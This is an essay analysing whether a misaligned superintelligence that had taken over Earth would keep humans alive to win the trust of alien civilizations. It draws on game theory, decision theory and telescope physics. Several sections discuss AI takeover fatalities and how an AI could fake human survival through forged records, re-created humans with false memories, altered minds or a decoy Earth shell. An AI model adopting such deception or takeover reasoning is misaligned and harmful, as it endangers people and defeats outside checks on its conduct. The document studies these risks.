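# Would an AI keep humans alive because it expects to meet alien civilizations?

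## What the argument says and what it assumes

A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some researchers expect that if people built one, lost control of it and had not made it care about them, everyone would die. A small body of writing, most of it forum posts and open letters, proposes that such an AI might spare humans anyway, because it may one day meet a civilization from another star and living humans might be useful to it then. This reason is selfish, so it could apply to an AI that doesn't like people, share their values or obey them, as long as the AI wants its own goals served and looks far enough ahead.

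The argument is about an indifferent AI, one whose goals give no weight, for or against, to human welfare. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with as many paperclips as possible. The argument also assumes that this AI already holds effectively all power on Earth, so humans can't threaten it and have nothing to offer it.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

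More matter and energy help with almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips needs metal and energy, and so does one whose goal is to prove theorems, because it needs computers. The nearest large supplies are the Earth and the Sun, and an AI could kill people by using them without setting out to kill anyone. If it surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a shell of orbiting solar collectors, sunlight stops reaching the Earth and the biosphere freezes. If it takes the planet apart for materials, or runs so much industry there that the oceans boil, people die sooner.

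An AI could mine both the asteroids and the Earth, and it gains from each as long as the yield exceeds the effort. It therefore has a reason to use the Earth even though, as a common reply points out, space holds far more. Using nearby energy could also let it build its probes a little sooner. Because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies permanently out of range, an earlier start would give it slightly more of the reachable universe (the region that a probe launched now could ever reach).

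A swarm of solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose almost no power, because the Earth covers only about five parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. A superintelligence would have to keep the gap aligned with the Earth as it orbits, and keep it clear as collectors fail and drift. It could do this easily, but if it were indifferent to humans, it would have no reason to.

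Humans are also a hazard to the AI because, having built one superintelligence, they may build another. The second one could rival the AI, which unaided humans could not do. The AI could guard against this by watching people forever, but killing them early may be simpler.

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), agrees that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he guesses, on a topic he calls very speculative, that a takeover by misaligned AIs (AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) would kill about half of all living people in expectation and would cause human extinction about 25% of the time. His estimates are not higher largely because he thinks the AIs would probably have at least a small motive to spare people. Possible sources of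 that motive include trade with aliens and the AIs' own preferences. He does not estimate separately how much the prospect of trade with aliens would reduce the risk.

Greenblatt distinguishes three causes of death in an AI takeover. People might die because killing them helps the AI seize or keep power, because industry destroys the conditions they need to live, or because the AI actively wants them dead. Even a very weak motive to keep people alive could be enough to prevent the deaths from industry, since sparing people at that stage takes few resources. It would probably not restrain an AI that needed mass killing to win. So the prospect of meeting aliens matters mainly for people who are still alive after the takeover.

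By definition, an indifferent AI's goals give humans no protection. Instrumental value, the value a thing has only as a means to some other goal, could still protect them, but that protection can end. Horses had great instrumental value as transport until motor vehicles did the job more cheaply, and then their numbers collapsed. Many horses are alive today because some people enjoy having them around, and an indifferent AI would feel nothing like that about humans.

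Instrumental value also would not guarantee humans much. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a slight motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. Whether it kept eight billion people or a few hundred, and in what conditions, would depend on what it wanted them for.

### What humans could be for

The argument concerns first contact between the region that an AI from Earth controls and an alien civilization or its AI. Writers have suggested three ways humans might then be useful to the AI from Earth. Humans might show how it treats others, because aliens who find its creators alive and well may conclude that it can be trusted around weaker beings. They might help it understand alien minds, because humans are an intelligent species that evolved, and whoever built an alien AI presumably evolved too. They might also give it something to trade,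 if some aliens would offer it something it wants in return for the humans' safety or for access to them.

These uses are quite different, and an objection that sinks one may leave another untouched. Yet all of them need the same five things to be true:

1. The AI expects an encounter, or at least gives one a probability that it cannot ignore.
2. It cares about results that far off.
3. Living humans change the result in its favor.
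4. Nothing cheaper would do the same.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

The assumption that an AI would expect to meet aliens is easier to accept than it looks, because aliens don't have to exist. An AI that is merely unsure has some reason to keep humans alive, since they may turn out to be useful and their extinction would be hard to undo. This protection is provisional, because the AI would lose that reason if it later became confident that it was alone.

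Caring about the result is more demanding, because an encounter may be hundreds of millions of years away. An AI that heavily discounts the future would not give up even a month of growth for something so distant. Greenblatt offers a partial answer in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, observing that impatient AIs are less likely to take over. They have less to gain from a conquest whose benefits take time to arrive, and they are readier to accept a deal from humans. If that is right, the AIs that end up in charge would tend to be patient, though not necessarily patient enough to care about outcomes over cosmic timescales.

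Keeping humans alive might not help the AI when it meets aliens. The aliens might be unable to learn how the AI had treated its creators, or might not care. The balance of power also matters. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a post examining the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that advanced civilizations may share norms, defines a norm as a standard that several parties keep because each expects the others to keep it. It defines domination as an arrangement in which one party can impose its will with negligible effort or loss. An AI that met much weaker aliens would have little need of their approval. The approval of much stronger aliens might matter a great deal, but the AI would have to guess what they approve of long before meeting them. Humans could even make things worse for the AI, for example by siding with the aliens.

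The argument assumes that an AI couldn't get the same benefit with fewer resources than it takes to keep humans alive. Horses lost most of their jobs because machines could do the same work for less money. An AI able to preserve brains, scans and genomes might benefit as much from stored copies as from a living population. It might also make something more useful than humans out of the same atoms.

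A simple inequality ties the five conditions together. Let p be the probability of an encounter, and let d be a number between 0 and 1 for how much the AI still cares about results that late. Let H be how much better the encounter goes for the AI with living humans than with no trace of them, and S how much better it goes with the best cheap substitute. Let C be the extra cost of living humans over that substitute, including the cost of guarding against them. Sparing people then pays when

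p × d × (H − S) > C

Suppose that C is one billionth of all the resources the AI will ever control, which is roughly what people have in mind when they say keeping humans alive would take few resources. Suppose also that an encounter has a one in a hundred chance of happening and that the AI does not discount the future. Living humans would then have to improve the outcome, compared with the substitute, by more than one ten-millionth of those resources, which is a low threshold. But if a stored copy does everything a living person would do, H − S is zero, so the left side is zero however likely the encounter is. The left side is also zero if the AI gives no weight to events so remote. In either case, the argument gives the AI no reason to use even a small amount of resources to keep humans alive.

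### Causal, acausal and simulation arguments

The argument so far has been causal, meaning that it depends on the physical effects of the AI's conduct. The AI does something to humans, aliens later find out or benefit, and they treat the AI differently as a result. For example, *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* (2025) proposes that humans broadcast a message asking any aliens who receive it to treat an AI more favorably if it has treated its creators well. If the AI later met those aliens, they could treat it better or worse depending on its past conduct.

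An acausal argument relies instead on correlation between the choices of agents who never interact. Suppose a civilization cares about beings like humans and is good at working out how other minds reason, but is so far from the AI that no signal will ever pass between them. It might devote a little of its territory to paperclips because it predicts that a paperclip-making AI, reasoning along the same lines, will spare its creators in return. The bargain depends entirely on each modeling the other correctly.

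In simulation arguments, an AI spares humans because it suspects that it may be in a simulation built to test how it treats weaker beings. The simulators can causally affect the AI by rewarding or punishing it, but the AI never has to meet an alien in space. Greenblatt likewise lists causal trade with aliens the AI encounters separately from acausal trade and simulations. Evidence about how far apart civilizations are and when they meet is crucial to the argument from causal trade but almost irrelevant to the other two.

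How much each argument influences an AI depends partly on how the AI makes decisions. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, has several models of this. An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the act that causes the best results. One that follows evidential decision theory picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen, so it considers what the act indicates as well as what it causes. One that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in other agents built like it.

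A purely causal reasoner has the weakest motive to spare humans. It will do so only while it expects their survival to lead to something it wants. The functional reasoner has the strongest motive. It treats its own choice as part of a policy that similar AIs elsewhere also follow, so if it prefers a universe where AIs in general show restraint, it has reason to show restraint itself. The evidential reasoner may spare its creators because it takes doing so as a good sign about its prospects among other civilizations. Or it may decide that ruthless agents are the ones that survive, and choose not to spare them because that would be evidence that it is ruthless.

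This ranking does not count against causal arguments, because agents of all three kinds care about the consequences of their actions and a sound causal argument would matter to any of them. An acausal argument would persuade only an AI that gives weight to the right correlations, and designers do not know whether a future superintelligence will. The causal argument assumes less about how the AI reasons but more about the physical universe, namely that aliens exist, that contact occurs and that living humans make a difference.

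### Where the idea comes from

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, were already arguing about this idea in 2012. Alexey Turchin, who writes on existential risk, developed it in *Message to Any Future AI*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, also discussed it, and in 2023 James Miller and several co-authors published an appeal to future superintelligences that drew on Turchin's work. An open letter, *Epistle to the Successor*, similarly appeals to the self-interest of future AIs. The discussion revived in 2025 with *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, and continued in 2026 with *What can we say about the cosmic host*.

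## Surviving humans as evidence that the AI can be trusted

Two civilizations that meet in space can gain a lot from peace, because they can trade, agree on a border and save the matter and energy they would otherwise put into weapons. But whichever lowers its defenses first takes a risk, since a partner that breaks the agreement may take more than the agreement was worth. Aliens who meet an AI from Earth therefore have reason to ask how it behaves when nobody can stop it. The AI once had effectively all power over its creators, so how it treated them is one piece of evidence.

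According to this argument, aliens who found living humans would judge the AI safer to deal with and offer it trade or an alliance. If they found that it had wiped out its creators, they would arm against it or exclude it from agreements open to others. The AI would foresee this when it took over Earth, perhaps hundreds of millions of years before meeting any aliens, and would keep humans alive to get the better treatment.

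### What Turchin and Miller proposed

Turchin uses the idea in *Message to Any Future AI* to answer an objection to the simulation argument. Donald Hobson, who commented on an early version, argued that an AI that cares only about the real world would ignore the chance that it is in a simulation, because nothing it does there can change the real world. Turchin replied that the argument works just as well with real observers in place of simulators. Alien AIs may eventually learn that the AI turned on its creators and would then trust it less in any later deal.

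Turchin also describes a pact between humans, the AI and distant observers, including aliens. Humans build the AI, the AI treats humans well, and the observers take its preservation of human values as evidence that it is benevolent. He presents the pact as an acausal deal, but the observers' part can also work causally if some of them later meet the AI and act on what they find.

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller et al., 2023) puts the argument directly to a future superintelligence. The aliens it meets may be evolved creatures rather than machines, and treating humans well may convince them that the AI is trustworthy. That trust could help the AI escape prisoner's dilemmas, in which each party does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The paper argues that even a small chance of such a meeting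 justifies the resources needed to keep people alive.

A good reputation helps when two sides expect to deal with each other many times, or when one side has to move first and trust the other to keep a bargain. Neighbors in space could be in both situations for a very long time. Reputation would not help the AI in a one-time prisoner's dilemma, because aliens who were sure it would cooperate could gain by betraying it.

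Miller and his co-authors also argue that if an AI kills people and takes their property, other AIs might think it does not respect property rights and be warier of trading with it. One reader of the letter, answering as an AI that wants only to make squiggles, asked why other unfriendly AIs would trust it any less in their own dealings with it.

### When survival is a signal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an act can reveal something about the person who does it even if the act itself is useless. Employers in his model cannot tell which applicants are able. Studying does not make anyone more productive, but able people find it easier. If a degree raises wages enough to justify an able person's effort but not anyone else's, only able people earn degrees, and employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability. Economists call such an act a costly signal, meaning one that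 reveals an agent's type because other types would lose more than they gained by copying it.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that keeps humans alive. Suppose aliens think the AI from Earth could be one of two types. A restrained AI keeps its agreements even when it could gain by breaking them, and a ruthless AI breaks them as soon as it would gain. Neither type cares about humans. To keep humans alive, the restrained type gives up a share c_R of all the resources it will ever control, and the ruthless type gives up a share c_K. The AI meets aliens with probability p, and their trust is then worth B on the same scale. For simplicity, suppose also that the AI does not discount the future and that nothing requiring fewer resources than living humans would earn the same trust.

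Each type keeps humans alive if the expected gain, p times B, exceeds its cost. The survival of humans therefore separates the types only if

c_R < pB < c_K

| Expected gain pB | Restrained AI | Ruthless AI | What aliens learn from living humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below both costs | Lets humans die | Lets humans die | They find none |
| Above c_R but below c_K | Keeps humans alive | Lets humans die | The AI is restrained |
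| Above both costs | Keeps humans alive | Keeps humans alive | Nothing |

In the earlier example, keeping humans alive uses one billionth of the AI's resources, whichever type it is, and the chance of an encounter is one in a hundred. If the aliens' trust is worth a thousandth of the AI's resources, pB is one hundred-thousandth of them. That is ten thousand times what keeping humans alive uses, so both types do it. Aliens who thought before the encounter that the AI had a 30% chance of being restrained still think so afterwards, because a ruthless AI would have been just as likely to arrive with living humans.

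This is a problem for the argument because its supporters usually stress how few resources it would take to spare people, and the fewer it takes, the weaker the evidence that the AI can be trusted. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could make humans almost harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If that were all it took to spare them, a ruthless AI could copy good behavior even more easily.

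Human survival would be only slightly better evidence if keeping humans alive took more resources from a ruthless AI than from a restrained one. If the ruthless type had to give up two billionths of its resources and the restrained type one billionth, survival would distinguish them only if pB fell between those figures. With a one in a hundred chance of an encounter, trust would have to be worth between one and two ten-millionths of the AI's resources. Peace with another civilization could easily be worth more than that, in which case both types would keep humans alive.

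Both types of AI would give up the same atoms and sunlight, so it is also hard to see why the sacrifice would be greater for one than for the other. Patience is the most likely source of a difference. With the original numbers, an AI lets humans die only if it values results at the time of the encounter less than one ten-thousandth as much as the same results today. Living humans would then show that the AI was at least somewhat patient when it took over. Aliens might find that reassuring because a patient agent has more to lose by ruining a long relationship, although it can also wait a very long time for the right moment to betray someone.

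A ruthless AI may also gain more from being trusted than a restrained one, because it can collect the benefits of a deal and then break it. That would give it more reason to look trustworthy, making the two types harder to tell apart.

An AI could try to show that it is different by giving humans much more than they need to survive. A billionaire who gives away half her fortune provides better evidence of her character than one who gives ten dollars. Suppose the ruthless type is more impatient, so that giving humans the same resources is twice as great a loss to it as to the restrained type. If pB is one hundred-thousandth, the ruthless type would copy any gift up to one two-hundred-thousandth of the AI's resources. To stand out, the restrained type would have to give more than that, which is five thousand times the share needed just to keep humans alive. Turchin's pact would require at least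 a thousandth, which is more than trust is worth to either type on these numbers. If giving were an equal loss to both types, observers couldn't tell them apart by a gift of any size.

If the signal worked, humans with a restrained AI would be rich. Humans with a ruthless AI would be worse off than if the signal had failed, because their AI could not pass for restrained and would have no reason to keep anyone alive.

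### Why humans might live even if their survival proves nothing

A clean criminal record is only weak evidence of good character, because most people have one. People still try to keep theirs clean, since many employers turn away applicants with convictions. Similarly, the survival of an AI's creators may be only weak evidence that the AI can be trusted, but the AI could still keep them alive because alien civilizations might refuse to deal with an AI that had killed its creators.

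Suppose aliens treat extermination as proof that an AI is ruthless, and otherwise keep their original opinion of it. An AI that let humans die would save a billionth of its resources but lose an expected hundred-thousandth, so trustworthy and ruthless AIs alike would keep humans alive. The aliens would then learn nothing about the AI from finding living humans, but their threat would still have saved people, even though they never had to carry it out.

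Keeping humans alive to win the aliens' trust works only if the aliens are willing to trust an AI they have learned nothing about. Suppose they gain G from a deal if the AI honors it, lose L if the AI breaks it, and think the AI is restrained with probability q. They accept the deal if qG is greater than (1 − q)L, so q must exceed L / (G + L). If they would lose nine times as much from betrayal as they would gain from honesty, they need to be more than 90% confident that the AI is restrained. Aliens who start at 30% will refuse even if they find eight billion happy people, unless roughly nineteen out of twenty ruthless AIs would have let their creators die.

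If every AI spares its creators, aliens waste any effort they put into checking whether a particular AI did. But if they stop checking, AIs can let their creators die without penalty. The aliens would not have to check often, though. With the numbers above, an AI would still spare people if it expected more than a one in ten thousand chance that aliens would check. Aliens might keep checking that often because some AIs would have killed their creators anyway, for instance while fighting for power or before they had thought about aliens.

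### The equilibrium in which nobody looks

Turchin hopes that sparing creators would be a Nash equilibrium even among AIs whose goals are all as far from human values as making paperclips. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own behavior. Each AI would spare its creators to show the others that it was not a defector and was worth having as a partner.

The model partly supports his argument. If aliens punish extermination, an AI does best by sparing its creators. If aliens believe that only ruthless AIs exterminate their creators, it makes sense for them to refuse to deal with AIs that do.

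But it is also an equilibrium for no AI to keep its creators alive. In that case, aliens cannot tell a restrained AI from a ruthless one by asking what happened to its creators, so they don't ask. They judge newcomers in other ways, such as by their strength or their behavior at the border. Keeping humans alive would use resources and bring the AI nothing in return, so no AI does it.

Suppose aliens trust no AI they meet, so AIs have no reason to keep humans alive for the meeting. An AI could break this pattern by bringing living humans with it, but it would gain only if the aliens drew the right conclusion from something they had never expected to see. In 1987 the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for such cases. After an unexpected act, observers should rule out any type of actor that could not have gained from it, even if the observers had responded as favorably as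 possible. If a ruthless AI would lose more by keeping humans than it could ever gain from being trusted, the aliens should conclude that an AI with living humans is restrained. Restrained AIs would foresee this and start sparing their creators, so the aliens' distrust of every AI would not last.

If keeping humans alive takes only a billionth of the AI's resources, though, a ruthless AI could also gain from showing them to aliens. The test therefore rules out neither type, and the bad equilibrium survives. The test is also indecisive when every AI is expected to spare its creators and aliens meet one that killed them. Either type would have gained by killing its creators and keeping the resources if the aliens had trusted it anyway. The aliens may therefore treat the killing as proof of ruthlessness, but the test doesn't require them to.

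Cho and Kreps also described a stricter test, which attributes an unexpected step to the type that would take it under the wider range of responses. If both types give up the same amount to keep humans alive but trust is worth more to the ruthless type, the ruthless type has more to lose by letting them die. Aliens who found that an AI had let its humans die should then suspect that it was the restrained type. That would reverse the belief that keeps humans alive. A difference in patience would restore the belief if it were large enough to outweigh the difference in how much the types value trust.

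A minority of aliens who care about created or evolved beings for their own sake could affect the AI's decision more than inferences about its trustworthiness would. These aliens would look for the AI's creators and reward it for sparing them, regardless of what their survival revealed about the AI's type. On the numbers above, the AI would have reason to spare humans if just over one alien civilization in ten thousand behaved like this. However, some aliens might prefer the AI to have killed its creators, and those would have to be subtracted. The AI needs the first group to outnumber the second only slightly, but nobody knows the size of either, and the second could be larger.

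Aliens and AIs that cannot communicate might also converge on a rule because it stands out, as two people who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. "Do not kill your creators" is a good candidate, since every AI has creators whatever its goals are. Competing rules also stand out, such as leaving every living planet alone or attacking nobody who can hit back. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a broadcast, which could help by stating the rule about creators and promising that humans would apply it to alien AIs too, but only if the AI thought that somebody might have heard it.

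The AI might also want the rule for its own protection. Signals take so long to cross a galaxy that it could not fully control the copies it sent out, and some might drift towards other goals. Miller and his co-authors suggest that sparing humans would help establish a pattern of agents not eliminating their creators, which would make the AI safer from its own copies. *Epistle to the Successor* presents this as a norm with exceptions for overridingly strong reasons. But a copy that had drifted far enough to attack its maker would presumably decide by weighing its own gains and losses, and it would know that its maker had spared humans for equally selfish reasons.

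### Humans as ambassadors

Even if humans' survival alone proves nothing, Miller and his co-authors suggest that they could serve as ambassadors to alien species and convey the AI's respect for biological life. They add that aliens might be able to tell the survivors of an old civilization from people the AI had recently made, for example because the aliens had received radio signals from Earth, and that this would affect how much the aliens trusted the AI.

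Human ambassadors could give aliens more evidence about the AI than the mere survival of humans would. They could describe how the AI had handled disputes with them, whether it had kept its promises, and what happened when keeping a promise became inconvenient. Aliens considering a long agreement would want to know this. A ruthless AI would also find such a record harder to produce, since it would have to behave well in thousands of small matters over a very long time.

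Surviving humans would be in the AI's power, so aliens would discount their praise of it, much as people discount what a hostage says on camera. To be convincing, the humans would have to be free to complain about the AI, leave with the aliens or side with them against it. Each of these freedoms would be a risk to the AI, which would have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for their testimony.

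A hostile reply to Miller's letter, which reuses its main title, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, argues that a few thousand humans would provide every benefit the letter promises. The AI could house them in a rotating space habitat and shut off life support or release sedatives if they caused trouble. That might be enough for aliens who only wanted to see some humans alive, but it would be terrible evidence that the AI can be trusted, because the first visitor to ask about the sedatives would learn how the AI treats beings in its power.

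So humans kept as ambassadors might live better than those kept as specimens, though not necessarily in larger numbers. A small, well-treated and self-governing community could be enough. After hundreds of millions of years, its members could describe their own lives, but their knowledge of the takeover would come from records that the AI had controlled all along.

### Would aliens care?

The hostile reply predicts that most aliens will be AIs, and advises an AI from Earth to ally with other machines that escaped their makers. If those allies were outnumbered, the AI could hide and improve its technology until it caught up.

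An alien AI that had killed its own creators might still prefer an honest partner. But if it kept its own agreements, it would have little reason, from its own example, to think that AIs that kill their creators also break their word. It would also have no wish to support a rule against killing one's creators, because it had broken that rule itself. It might even find living humans suspicious and wonder whether they still controlled the other AI and could overrule its promises.

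Other alien AIs might still serve the species that built them, and would want to know whether the newcomer was a danger to that species. Its treatment of humans would be good evidence, because humans are also evolved beings much weaker than the AI. Aliens who had never built a superintelligence would have the same worry about themselves. But human survival alone would not reassure them much if they knew that a ruthless AI could keep humans alive at little loss to itself. They would also want to know how humans lived, and what would happen to them once the AI no longer needed to impress anyone.

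Miller and his co-authors also suggest that aliens might care about humans because they are relatives. Simple life may have spread long ago from one planet to several others, including Earth. Or an industrial civilization may have arisen on Earth long before humans and left descendants elsewhere in the universe. There is no evidence for either story, and such distant kinship offers little protection, since humans eat mushrooms even though they are related to them. Aliens whose last common ancestor with humans was a microbe would be just as closely related to moss, so an AI could preserve a relative of theirs without keeping humans alive.

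Some aliens might object to the AI for reasons unrelated to how it treated its creators. Miller and his co-authors suggest that aliens might prefer the universe roughly as it is and not want a paperclip maximizer in it. *Epistle to the Successor* adds that they might take offense at large engineering works on planets and stars. An AI could keep every human alive and still offend such aliens by converting many other solar systems into factories. It may also have already met other species, and aliens would probably learn more from how it treated those strangers than from how it treated its creators.

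The behavior of states is a rough guide to how powerful agents judge each other's treatment of the weak. In 2010 Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice over Antarctic whaling, and it won in March 2014. About a week later, the two governments announced that they had finished negotiating a trade agreement. Australia cared enough about whales to go to court, but it did not take whaling as a sign that Japan would cheat on tariffs. Australia went further with Indonesia in 2011, suspending live cattle exports for about a month after television footage showed cruelty in Indonesian slaughterhouses, but the two countries remained partners.

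If aliens thought about humans as Australians think about whales and cattle, an AI that killed its creators would draw some protest and lose a few deals. That might be enough to protect people, because on the same numbers as before, the penalty would only have to exceed one ten-millionth of the AI's resources. But Australians already had some sympathy for whales and cattle, and they rarely ask how other countries treat krill. We don't know which of these attitudes aliens would have toward humans.

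### Does sparing the weak predict honesty towards equals?

Turchin appeals to the proverbial advice to judge people by how they treat those weaker than themselves, such as children, pets or employees. This works to some extent for people because the same feelings often govern how they treat the weak and how they treat their equals. Someone with little sympathy or guilt may be cruel to a dog and also cheat a business partner.

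An AI need not work like this. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes the practical benefits of keeping agreements from the human feeling of honor. People sometimes feel bound by an agreement even after the other side has done its part and can do nothing more for them. A capable AI could get the benefits without the feeling. It might keep every bargain with an equal because it would lose future deals by cheating, yet disregard beings that had nothing to trade.

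Governments have sometimes bargained carefully with their rivals while taking land from people too weak to stop them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, European powers agreed on rules for recognizing one another's claims to the African coast, and no African ruler took part. A rival who wanted to know whether France would respect a border would have learned little from how France treated the Congolese.

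Turchin's other argument from weakness to honesty uses a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveler stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he is going to pay on arrival. Once he is safe, the traveler has no selfish reason to pay. If the driver can tell that he won't, she leaves him behind. Turchin compares the AI to the traveler. Humans have already given it existence, and it returns the favor by being kind to them. An AI that kills them has shown that it does not return favors it has already received.

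The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the driver helps only if the traveler will pay, while people could build an AI without asking it for anything in return or being able to tell whether it would keep its word. If the AI then killed them, aliens might see the killing as cruel or wasteful, but not as a broken agreement. But if the AI had promised people safety in exchange for being switched on, or for their surrender, and then killed them as soon as it no longer needed them, aliens would have good reason to hold the broken promise against it.

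Aliens who meet the AI as equals may still worry about how it will behave if they expect it to grow faster than they do and become much stronger. An agreement between equals can rest on each side's power to retaliate, but an agreement that must outlast a shift in power needs some other support. The AI's treatment of humans is a good precedent because humans were once the stronger party and could have switched off early versions of it. If the AI had made promises to humans while it was weak and kept them long after humans had lost the power to help or harm it, the aliens would have a reason to trust its word.

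## Whether aliens could check how the AI treated its creators

An AI that kills its creators may have hundreds of millions of years to fake evidence that it spared them before it meets any aliens. By then it controls the archives, the planet and any humans it chooses to show. If it can convincingly fake human survival, aliens who find living humans can't tell from them what happened on Earth, and aliens who understand this won't bother to check.

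### When faking pays

Suppose that keeping humans alive uses a share c of the AI's resources and faking their survival uses a smaller share f. Real survivors earn the aliens' trust, worth pB in expectation as before. A fake earns the same trust unless the aliens expose it, which happens with probability e, and then it earns nothing. The AI does better with real humans if

e × pB > c − f

In the earlier example, c is one billionth of the AI's resources and pB is one hundred-thousandth. Even if the fake takes no resources, the AI should keep real humans as long as the chance of exposure is above one in ten thousand. Keeping people alive takes so few resources that their survival is weak evidence of the AI's character, but this also protects them, because a fake would save the AI so little.

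However, a superintelligence might well produce a fake that fails less than once in ten thousand times, especially if the aliens know nothing about humans except what it shows them. Faking also lets it delay using resources, since real humans need them from the takeover onwards and a fake is needed only if the AI meets aliens. If aliens come to expect perfect fakes, B falls to zero, and the AI has no reason to keep humans or to imitate them.

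### What each fake would have to fool

The simplest fake is a set of records, such as films, letters and census returns, showing that humans lived well under the AI. Aliens could compare the records with one another and with physical traces on Earth, but an AI that wrote all the records could make them consistent, and it could alter the traces too. It could even tamper with the spacecraft humans had already launched. Voyager 1, the most distant, is only about one light day away, so a probe traveling at 90% of the speed of light would catch it in little more than a day.

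The AI could also re-create humans from stored genomes or brain scans shortly before contact. They would pass any medical test because they would be human. To fool aliens who asked about their past, the AI could give them false memories and cemeteries full of false ancestors. The deception would be hard to detect because the humans would believe what they said.

A third possibility is that the AI keeps the original population alive, with an entirely genuine history, but alters people so that they seem content. Aliens might detect this by talking to people or examining their brains, but only if they knew what unaltered humans were like. They could also take some people away from the AI to see whether they changed their minds, but those people's brains would still be altered. People might also have chosen to make themselves happier, and aliens would struggle to tell that from a change the AI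 had made.

### Light that the AI cannot overtake

The AI cannot control light and radio waves that left Earth before it took power, because nothing it sends can catch them. Suppose the aliens live 0.5 billion light years away and the AI launches probes at 90% of the speed of light just after the takeover. Ignoring cosmic expansion, light from the takeover reaches the aliens after 500 million years, and the probes arrive after about 556 million. By then, the aliens see Earth as it was about 56 million years after the takeover. At this probe speed, the gap between the two arrivals grows by one year for every nine light years of distance.

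The aliens therefore get a long warning, but the last light from before the takeover has already passed them. They cannot ask an outpost farther from Earth to look for that light, because their message would stay 56 million years behind it. Apart from faint echoes off dust or gas, they can use the light only if they recorded it when it arrived, long before they had any reason to suspect the AI.

### The telescope they would need

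Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening, limits how much detail a telescope can show. It blurs together objects separated by less than about 1.22 λ/D radians, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the telescope. From half a billion light years away, the Earth and the Sun are about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ radians apart. To separate them in green light, the aliens would need a telescope about 21,000 kilometers across, which is wider than the Earth, or an array of smaller mirrors spread over that distance.

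The aliens would also need to collect enough light. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (Turyshev, 2025) calculates how many photons would reach a telescope from a copy of the Earth 33 light years away. At half a billion light years, the planet would be more than 200 trillion times fainter. Each square kilometer of telescope would receive about one photon of its visible light every thirty years.

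A telescope twice as far from a planet collects the same number of photons per hour and sees the same detail if it is twice as wide, so results for nearby planets can be scaled up to greater distances. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017), which examines oxygen as a sign of life, shows the spectrum of the Earth that a 15-meter space telescope could record from 33 light years away in 30 hours. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far away present-day instruments could detect signs of human technology, including nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel. *Are we visible to advanced alien civilizations?* (Osmanov, 2023) does the same for large structures, assuming much more advanced telescopes.

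| What the aliens want to see | Published example | Width needed at 0.5 billion light years |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of a living Earth | 15 m at 33 light years, in 30 hours | 230,000 km |
| Nitrogen dioxide at its 1980 peak | 6 m at 5.7 light years, in 300 hours | 530,000 km |
| City lights | 6 m at 0.036 light years, in 300 hours | 83 million km |
| Map of the Earth, 10 pixels across | 162 km at 33 light years | 2.5 billion km |
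| A structure 10 m long | Array 1.5 billion km wide at 3,000 light years | 26 light years |

Earth's spectrum would be enough to reveal a biosphere. Oxygen absorbs light at particular wavelengths, and plants strongly reflect near-infrared light. *Earthshine observation of vegetation and implication for life detection on other planets* (2007) reports that vegetation raises the whole Earth's near-infrared brightness by up to 5%, so aliens could detect it even if they saw the planet only as a dot.

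At one kilogram per square meter, a mirror 230,000 kilometers wide would have only about four times the mass of Mars's small moon Phobos. Aliens could also collect the same number of photons from the Earth with less mirror area by extending the exposure to a thousand years. They would then need mirrors with the total area of a dish about 430 kilometers wide. They would still have to spread the mirrors over at least 21,000 kilometers, and stray light would increase the area they needed.

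Aliens would find it harder to have been watching the right planet at the right time. More than a hundred thousand large galaxies lie within half a billion light years of any observer. If each has a billion planets worth watching, and a telescope can observe only one at a time, taking a 30-hour spectrum of every planet once a century would require more than three billion of the large telescopes, with a combined mass of about 24 Earths. A civilization that had spread through many galaxies could build them, but it would need some reason to keep such a thorough archive.

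### What the light would show

Light that left Earth before the takeover could show aliens that the planet had life and perhaps that somebody there was burning fuel, but not how the AI treated anyone after it took power. Aliens could use this light only to check what the AI later told them about Earth's past.

The light that leaves Earth over the next 56 million years would cover the period in which the AI either kept humans alive or killed them. Aliens could use it to detect an extermination that was a by-product of industry. If the AI boiled the oceans or blocked the sunlight, they would see the signs of vegetation disappear quickly and the oxygen fade over a few million years.

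Aliens could not detect that an AI had killed everyone if it used an engineered disease and left the forests alone. Nitrogen dioxide levels would fall, but they would also fall if people stopped burning fuel. Sheikh and colleagues note that levels are already two to three times lower than at their 1980 peak. Aliens could also wrongly conclude that the AI's creators were dead if it boiled the oceans but moved people into a shelter first.

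The AI could also fake the light that leaves the Earth later. The Earth would appear as a single dot to any telescope narrower than about 250 million kilometers, so the AI could replace it with a hollow shell of the right size and color. At one kilogram per square meter, the shell would use less than a ten-billionth of the Earth's mass, leaving the rest for the AI to use as it liked. The shell would be too light to move the Sun as the Earth does, but the Earth changes the Sun's speed by only about 9 centimeters per second.

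The AI would need to have the shell ready before it took the planet apart. If it thought of the aliens a century later, light showing the Earth missing would already be on its way, and the AI could not call it back. Old light is therefore a better defense against an AI that decides on the deception afterward than against one that planned it from the start.

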